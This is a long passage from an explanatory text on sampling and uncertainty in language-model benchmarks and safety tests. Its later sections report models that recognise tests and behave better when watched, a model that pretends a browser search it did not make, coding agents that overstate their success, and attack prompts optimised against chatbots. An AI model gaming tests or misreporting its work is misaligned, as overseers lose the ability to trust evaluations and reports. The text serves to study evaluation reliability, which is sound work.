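Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, though more attempts per question narrow the interval.

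Separating the two kinds of variation also helps an evaluator decide what to collect next. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether an argument is valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions, and less between attempts at the same question, than results on the argument task. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval on the table task therefore needs more questions, while repeated attempts would help more on the argument task.

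The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest form, the chance p of a correct answer follows

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

and the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve whose width the analyst estimates from the data. Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole curve. For example, if a model's ability is 1 and the difficulties average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the model gets 73% on a question of average difficulty but only about 65% overall.

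Mixed models get their extra precision from extra assumptions. The simple form assumes that question difficulties follow a particular distribution, and that a question that is hard for one of the tested models is equally hard for the rest. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that questions about teaching, diet and caregiving clearly violated the second assumption, and that letting the tested models' relative strengths differ by domain greatly improved the fit. An analyst can find such problems in the results and add terms to the equation. But mixed models also assume that the questions are a random sample of the population, which the analyst can't check from the results.

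### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate draw. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller brought *clustered standard errors*, an established method in the social sciences, to language-model evaluation to deal with this. The method starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds

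(1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. At that level of precision, the 9,622 questions are worth about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered figure was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

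When all groups have the same size m, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between results on two questions from the same group. If r is 0, grouping does no harm. If r is 1, each group counts as a single question.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of sources affects a score's error by drawing many small benchmarks from larger ones. One of the larger ones, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the model's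 true score in only 51% of the draws.

Grouping matters less in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, because tasks from one code repository have less in common than problems from one template. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the score's standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, making it about as precise as a score from 26 random tasks. When all 40 came from a single repository, intervals from resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there was no other repository to compare with. Qiu got good intervals by estimating r from ten other systems' published results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

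The usual margin of error, ±1.96 standard errors, can be absurd for a small benchmark, even without groups. For example, it is zero for a model that gets all 30 items right. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it when there are fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples.

Adding items doesn't reduce errors that come from the judge. A language model used as a judge may favour one system's style throughout the benchmark. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces this part of the error. If judges' biases towards particular systems have a standard deviation of 3 points, two systems scored by one judge must differ by at least 1.96 × √(2 × 3²) = 8.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, even if the benchmark has a million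 items.

### A random draw that nobody made

All these intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the questions, or the groups of questions, are a random sample from a population. Miller describes this population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". For most benchmarks, nobody listed this population or drew from it. Experts wrote the questions, or a team took them from an exam. Critics can fairly object that a 95% interval then has no clear meaning, because Neyman's guarantee depends on a real random draw.

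*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) covers the use of language models to select studies for medical and other reviews. It points out that when a test includes every abstract found for a review, the test covers the complete population, so sampling error is meaningless. Anyone who reports an interval should therefore say which population it refers to, such as other reviews on similar topics.

The intervals are still useful for rejecting weak claims. If a 2-point lead could easily arise by chance in an ideal random sample, it is no more convincing on hand-picked items. But a narrow interval is not evidence that the score holds for a model's users. In the rebuilt ImageNet test discussed earlier, accuracy fell by far more than chance could explain.

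### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average that holds however the items are chosen. For a population of N items, let Yⱼ be 1 if the model answers item j correctly and 0 if not, and let Rⱼ be 1 if item j is in the benchmark and 0 if not. Here avg denotes the average over the whole population, and f = n/N is the sampled fraction, which equals avg(R).

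The benchmark score is the number of correct answers in the benchmark divided by the number of items in it, or avg(RY) / f. Subtracting the population's true accuracy gives

error = avg(RY) / f − avg(Y) = ( avg(RY) − avg(R) × avg(Y) ) / f

The expression in the large brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Since R is 1 for a fraction f of the items and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Write σ for the standard deviation of Y and divide by f:

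error = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, including a convenience sample, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct. The correlation ρ measures how strongly an item's inclusion in the benchmark is associated with the model answering it correctly. The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the benchmark, and σ is larger when outcomes vary more.

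Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items from a population of a million, the model's true accuracy is 70%, and the correlation is 0.005. Then

error = 0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.458 = 0.023

and the model scores 72.3%. The standard error for a random sample of this size is 0.46 points, so the score is five standard errors too high. A random sample with a standard error of 2.3 points would have about 400 items. In this sense the *effective sample size* is 400, and the other 9,600 items have added nothing.

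Here, even a correlation of 0.005 means that an item is about 12% more likely to be in the benchmark if the model can answer it. To produce a score of 72.3%, the benchmark must include 1.03% of the items that the model gets right and 0.92% of those it gets wrong. A team could easily cause that much selection by leaving out confusing items or preferring tasks that are easy to check.

If the team collects another 10,000 items in the same way, with the same 12% preference, the score stays at 72.3% but the margin of error shrinks, so the wrong figure looks more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

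The identity also explains why random sampling works so well. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.001 for a population of a million. It shrinks as the population grows, which cancels the effect of the population's size. When selection isn't random, ρ need not shrink, and the error, measured in random-sampling standard errors, is ρ × √(N − 1). In a population of 100 million, a 1% sample with a correlation of 0.005 would still be off by 2.3 points, which is 50 standard errors. Its million items would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

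Nobody can estimate ρ from the benchmark alone, because R is 1 for every item in it. The estimate also requires the true population value, which pollsters learn after an election. Meng used a large online survey from the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million responses, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people.

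A large dataset can still give a more accurate average than a small random survey if it covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of a population with a random survey that contacts 1% and gets answers from 60% of those contacted. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large for the records as for the survey. If the records cover half the population, the factor drops to 13.

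### The vaccine surveys

In 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. This gave researchers a rare chance to check surveys against a population figure. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the surveys' estimates of the share of adults who had received at least one dose with the CDC's figure.

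| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The CDC's count was imprecise. If it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 points. Either way, the survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph. By April its effective sample size was below 10, which is plausible because a random sample of ten people would have a standard error of about 16 points. The smallest survey's intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

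The Facebook survey invited a random sample of Facebook users, so who ended up in the data depended on who uses Facebook and who chose to respond. Its operators weighted the responses by attributes such as age and gender, but not by education or race. People with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of the adult population, and they were less likely to have been vaccinated.

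Education was only part of the problem, since the Census Bureau weighted its survey by both education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that people in rural areas, or with certain political views, may have been both less likely to answer and less likely to get vaccinated. They also weighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, to roughly imitate the Facebook method, and it overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. This probably improved its accuracy more than the weights did.

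In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier version of the study on behalf of the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 to match it by summer. They also pointed out that some people may misreport their vaccination status, an error unrelated to who responds.

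This argument supports the survey's rankings well but its trends less well. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. An effective sample size applies to one use of the data, so the same dataset can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for one purpose and a random sample of thousands for another.

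A benchmark can also measure the gap between two models correctly when both scores are too high. Here Y in Meng's identity is the difference between the models' results on each item, and it has no correlation with inclusion if the benchmark favours items that are easier for both models to the same degree. The rebuilt ImageNet test, where the models kept nearly the same order, fits this pattern. Building a benchmark from questions that one of the models got wrong would distort the gap, because inclusion would then be correlated with the difference.

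### Reweighting a score

If the selection works through something the team can observe, such as the type of task, the team can correct for it. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's tasks are coding and 20% are other tasks, and an agent completes 80% of the coding tasks and 40% of the others. Its score is

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72

At a company where only 30% of requests are for coding, the expected figure is

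0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52

This method is called *post-stratification*. The team sorts the items into groups after collecting them, calculates the score in each group, and averages the scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Unlike the chatbot company at the start, the team doesn't know the inclusion probabilities, so it has to assume that the items in each group can be treated as a random sample of that group in the population.

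The team can get the same 52% by weighting each item by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the benchmark. Each coding task then counts 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 times, and each other task counts 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 times. *Importance weighting* extends this to items that don't fall into neat groups, by dividing the probability of meeting an item in the population by the probability of meeting it in the benchmark. To predict a model's performance on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one, *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) estimates both probabilities with neural networks that learn what the prompts in each dataset look like.

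Reweighting can change which system ranks first. Suppose a second agent completes 60% of both kinds of task. It loses to the first agent on the benchmark, 60% to 72%, but wins at the company, 60% to 52%. The two tie when half the tasks are coding. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, suggests reporting how far the task mix would have to shift before the leader changes. In this example, that distance is 30 percentage points.

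Such reversals may be less common in practice than leads too small to interpret. Huang compared the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in pairs, giving each code repository equal weight and ignoring leads below 2 points. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had no clear winner, and the result depended on the weighting in only one. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

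Teams can also group items by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different styles, and easy questions survived the rewriting more often than hard ones. To correct for this, it measured each original question's difficulty by the average score of all the models on it, grouped the questions by difficulty, and weighted each group by its share of the original dataset. Qiu used a similar correction on SWE-bench Verified. Giving each repository an equal chance of being drawn had made scores 3 to 4 points too low, and grouping by difficulty removed most of that error. It also reduced the standard deviation of a 40-task score to about 5.5 points, lower than for 40 random tasks without the correction.

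Giving every group equal weight is also a choice of population, and it can understate error. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model's knowledge as scattered points with gaps between them, where the model is less reliable. Users run into wide gaps more often than narrow ones because wide gaps take up more room. A benchmark that tests each gap once weights them all equally, so in the paper's basic case it reports half the average squared error that users experience. The paper proposes weighting each domain's score by its share in usage logs.

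### When reweighting fails

Reweighting gives the right answer only if the team knows each group's share of the population, the sample includes items from every group, and there is no selection bias within the groups.

When the assumed shares of two groups are wrong, the error in the overall score equals the error in the share times the difference in accuracy between the groups. If coding makes up 40% of the company's requests instead of the assumed 30%, and the accuracies differ by 40 points, the score is off by 4 points and the correct figure is 56%. A team that is unsure of the shares can report a range of scores, here 48% to 56% for a coding share between 20% and 40%. Usage logs give good estimates only of past shares.

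As with the insurer's missing letters, reweighting cannot correct for a group that has no examples in the sample. Suppose 30% of requests are for coding, 60% are for the other tasks in the benchmark, and 10% are for editing pictures, which the benchmark lacks. If the agent's accuracy is 80% on coding and 40% on the other tasks, the covered groups contribute 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.48 to its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if the agent fails every picture-editing request, to 58%, if it completes them all correctly. Huang labels such comparisons "unsupported" unless the analyst restricts the population to the covered groups or adds assumptions about the missing one.

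Selection within groups is the most serious problem because it doesn't show up in the data. Suppose the benchmark's creators picked unusually hard tasks for the smaller group, and the agent would complete 60% of the company's other tasks instead of 40%. Its true accuracy there is

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.66

Reweighting changed the score from 72%, which was 6 points too high, to 52%, which is 14 points too low. The error more than doubled because the new score relies heavily on the worst part of the benchmark. To check for this, the team could draw 50 of the company's own requests at random from each group and compare the results with the benchmark's.

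Finer groups leave less room for selection within each group. A team could, for example, divide coding into bug fixes, new features and refactoring. But the team would then need to know the population shares of more groups, and each group would contain fewer items, which makes empty groups more likely and the weights more extreme.

### What large weights cost

Weighting makes a score less precise because a few items decide much of the result. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise is

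(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of item i. If the benchmark in the example has 1,000 tasks, 800 of them count 0.375 times and 200 count 3.5 times, and the formula gives 390. The margin of error on the 52% is 4.8 points. With 300 coding tasks and 700 others it would have been 2.9, which is a reason to plan the group sizes before collecting if the team already knows the population's shares.

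For weighted scores, the middle factor in Meng's identity becomes √((1 − f + CV²) / f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ becomes the correlation between the outcome and the weighted inclusion. In the example, CV² is 1.56, so weighting increases the middle factor by 60% when the sampled fraction f is small. The weights reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than about 37%.

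The weighted score's margin of error grows quickly as a group's sample gets smaller. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks were not coding, each would count 70 times, and the margin of error would be 21 points. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which narrows the margin but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. With weights this large, the company would do better to test the agent on 200 requests drawn at random from its own log. The margin would be about 7 points, and the company would not have to assume anything about selection within groups.

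## Sampling for safety tests

A random sample of 200 requests is enough to estimate roughly how often an agent completes its tasks, but it would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. Some failures, such as giving someone working instructions for a nerve agent, may be unacceptable even once. Some of the requests that matter most also come from people who are trying to cause harm and will change their wording until something works.

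### Three populations for one failure rate

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot gave harmful help on 0.1% of test prompts, and that users send it ten million messages a month. The meaning of the 0.1% depends on where the prompts came from.

If they are a random sample of *ordinary use*, the chatbot will give about 10,000 harmful answers a month.

If the test prompts are a random sample of attempted misuse, the company also needs to know how common such attempts are. If one message in 1,000 is an attempt, there are 10,000 attempts a month and about ten succeed. But people who want something harmful can keep trying after a refusal. Someone who sends 1,000 different prompts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A claim about misuse should therefore include the number of attempts allowed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and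 Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that developers use different attempt limits, judges and assumptions about attackers, which makes their results hard to compare.

If the prompts come from a list meant to cover all conceivable harmful requests, the 0.1% rate of harmful answers applies only to that list. It can't be used to predict how many harmful answers the chatbot will give, because nobody knows how often people will send such requests. The list's creators could halve the rate by doubling the list with requests that every chatbot refuses. They also have to decide what counts as harmful, and *Measuring what Matters* gives "harmlessness" as an example of a target with a contested definition.

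Even for ordinary use, the target population depends on the product. OpenAI included conversational safety test results in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but warned that the results did not reflect the model's real-world risk. The model was for coding, and OpenAI did not intend to deploy it in a general chat application.

### How harm benchmarks choose their prompts

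No register of harmful requests exists, so creators of harm benchmarks usually start from a list of hazard types. Like O\*NET's list of tasks, this list gives them strata but no individual requests to sample.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests of AI systems. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three hired suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. One set of 12,000 prompts is for practice, and MLCommons keeps another 12,000 secret for the official grade. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category, split evenly between two kinds of user. One asks for harmful help outright, and the other knows a little about chatbots' safeguards and might claim to be a safety researcher.

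Both sets are random draws from the same pool of prompts, so the usual formulas apply to that pool. It is much less clear how the pool relates to what people really ask. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, but the benchmark contains no recorded requests from real users. Ghosh and colleagues say that privacy and the nature of the prompts would make collecting such requests almost impossible.

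AILuminate is a coverage sample because it has the same number of prompts for each hazard, and its overall grade counts a copyright prompt as much as a weapons prompt. A chatbot is graded "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers break the rules, which is 12 answers out of 12,000. All 12 could be about weapons, which would mean the chatbot failed on 1.2% of the weapons prompts, and only the separate grades for each hazard would show this. The lower grades compare the chatbot with a reference based on the best small, openly available models, so a chatbot's grade can drop if those models improve, even if its answers stay the same.

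*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the creators of an earlier version of AILuminate had found flaws that would give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them, but Ghosh and colleagues still list substantial limits. The benchmark follows American norms and consists of single prompts, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. It leaves out expert attackers, who adapt their prompts to a specific model and would succeed much more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation.

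Ghosh and colleagues consider the automatic grader the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. If it flagged 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for "Excellent".

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) bases its list of hazards on ten earlier datasets. The team merged the datasets' categories, split vague ones such as "illegal activities", and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the result. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fitted no category and revised the list, and the team repeated this until all four saw no need for further changes, ending with 44 categories. This procedure can reveal a missing hazard only if at least one of the ten datasets contains a prompt about it.

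The sorting showed that the earlier datasets had almost three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Xie and colleagues gave every category ten prompts, writing new ones where the old datasets had too few, for a total of 440. They call the earlier datasets imbalanced, using equal shares as the standard. But if people attempt fraud three times as often as they ask about self-harm, the old datasets were closer to a proportional sample of misuse. Equal shares are still reasonable, because a failure in a neglected category can do just as much damage. But with ten prompts per category, each prompt changes its category's score by 10 percentage points.

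The overall score also depends on what the list treats as unsafe. One of the 44 categories is legal advice, and only one of the more than 50 models tested consistently refused to give it. Xie and colleagues expect people to ignore any categories they consider acceptable, so two companies could reasonably report different scores for the same model.

They also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, using slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and other languages, and found that the wording considerably affected how often models refused. The 8,800 rewritten prompts cover many more phrasings of the same 440 requests.

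### What a test with no failures shows

Safety tests often end with few failures or none. If a chatbot fails on a share p of the population, the chance that n random prompts all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces no failures on n randomly sampled prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. This bound is close to 3/n, or about 0.1% for 3,000 prompts.

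| Random prompts, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses | Chance of seeing any failure if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 95% |

A system that passes a test of 3,000 prompts without a failure can still fail 10,000 times in ten million uses. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, about 97 out of 100 such tests would find no failures, even though ten million uses would still produce about 100.

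The table assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the prompts are independent. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound for 3,000 prompts rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 requests each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of a request pass or fail together, the bound is 1%.

The bound also requires a random sample from the population in the claim. If hired writers produced the 3,000 prompts, a result with no failures sets no statistical limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The writers may have made their prompts harder than what users send. The rate in ordinary use would then probably be lower than on the test, but this inference depends on a judgement about difficulty that is outside the formula. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are deliberately hard. They come from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI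 warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Even a random sample of past misuse attempts may not be enough to test a new model. Attackers look for prompts that work on that model and share them, so the attempts after its release will include more successful ones.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a failure. A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this likelihood as the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

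They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their forecast assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, if the probabilities have a certain common type of tail. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger n.

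Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the formula it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing, but 100,000 prompts would typically include one that elicits the behavior about once in 60 tries.

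Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the highest values. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

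Many prompts that each rarely produce a harmful answer can also add up to a large risk. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

The method depends on three conditions that a developer can't fully check before release. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, the ten highest values must already lie on the predictable part of the curve, and the curve must continue in the same way beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many prompts as a test contains. They didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. In the experiment on dangerous substances, a single language model wrote the misuse prompts,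 and human attackers may write more effective ones.

### Replaying real conversations

For ordinary use, the logs of a developer's existing product are a much better sampling frame. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its logs. The team draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the team grades real traffic the same way to check its forecasts.

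The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in seven, hardly better than chance. These prompts also came from real conversations, so they probably predicted poorly because OpenAI had selected them for past failures.

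The simulation also produced a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking and that a test written for known problems would not have covered. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have caught this before release. This is weak evidence that the audit would catch other failures, because this one was fairly common and is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in that traffic.

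Forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of them. Its largest error was on the calculator trick, for which it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the true figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI can fix, and not from changes in what users asked.

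The study's logs also exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. People planning something harmful may well be more common in some of these groups. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would have only a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it with weights, as in any stratified sample. OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for the rarest failures.

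Outside researchers usually can't see such logs, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is still accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of them. This is a convenience sample, so the rate may not hold for other companies, but it comes from real tasks rather than traps that a tester designed.

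### When the model can tell that it is a test

Even realistic prompts can give misleading results if something else about the test reveals its purpose and the model then behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed conversations, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from several traditional benchmarks and safety tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were among the clues.

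Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it takes an input to be a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test items and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate will be about 1.0% in the test and 4.8% in use. Reweighting would have to rely on the 1% of test items that the model didn't recognise, which is 30 items in a test of 3,000.

Recent models show more signs of recognising tests, although the trend is uneven. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports internal signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from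 almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But the trade publication Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Fewer mentions are only partly reassuring, since models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

These figures don't show how much the behaviour changes, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting that. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives one estimate from a small experiment using a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without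 the line and 53% with it. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Safety tests can make models look worse than they are, as well as better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between test and real behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning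 that it would obey in real work.

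## Documenting and judging a claim of representativeness

A dataset alone doesn't show which list its items came from, what chance each had of being picked, or what the creators threw away. Only the creators know these things, so a reader can judge a claim of representativeness only as far as the creators documented them.

### What the documentation should answer

The datasheet mentioned at the start comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021). In answering its questions about sampling, creators should say whether the dataset contains every possible instance or is a sample from a larger set, what that set is, and how they drew the sample, including any sampling probabilities. They should also say whether the sample is representative and how they verified this. If it isn't, they should explain why, for example because they wanted a more varied set or couldn't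 get some of the instances. *3.4.1.2 Data Curation*, part of the nonprofit Partnership on AI's guidance on documenting AI systems, adds a question about how the creators corrected for sampling error.

A creator can still answer "yes, it is representative" without choosing among the word's many meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard therefore propose three further sets of questions, which fit into a datasheet or a shorter description:

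1. *Purpose.* Why did you collect the data, what is the target population, and what is the AI system for?
2. *Method.* Were you aiming for reflection, coverage or representatives, and how did you draw the sample? The answer should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the procedure.
3. *Evaluation.* Is the sample representative in the sense you chose, or at least good enough for the purpose? Give measurements where possible, and list the known limitations.

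Suppose a company has an app that identifies the disease on a tomato leaf from a photo, and the company publishes a test set of 1,400 photos. Here are two ways its staff could fill in the form.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target population | To advance research on tomato diseases. | To estimate how often the app names the right disease in photos that Dutch users upload from May to September 2026. |
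| Larger set | Photos from growers. | The app's log, with 60,000 photos from users who agreed to research use. It lacks the third of users who refused. |
| Concept | A representative sample. | Coverage of outdoor and greenhouse plants, with weights that restore the log's proportions. |
| Method | We selected diverse, high-quality images. | We drew 800 of the 48,000 outdoor photos and 600 of the 12,000 greenhouse photos at random, and kept the blurred ones. Each outdoor photo stands for 60 in the log and each greenhouse photo for 20. |
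| Evaluation | The dataset is large and covers many conditions. | July photos make up 31% of the weighted sample and 30% of the log. Only six photos show bacterial canker, so we give no figure for it. |

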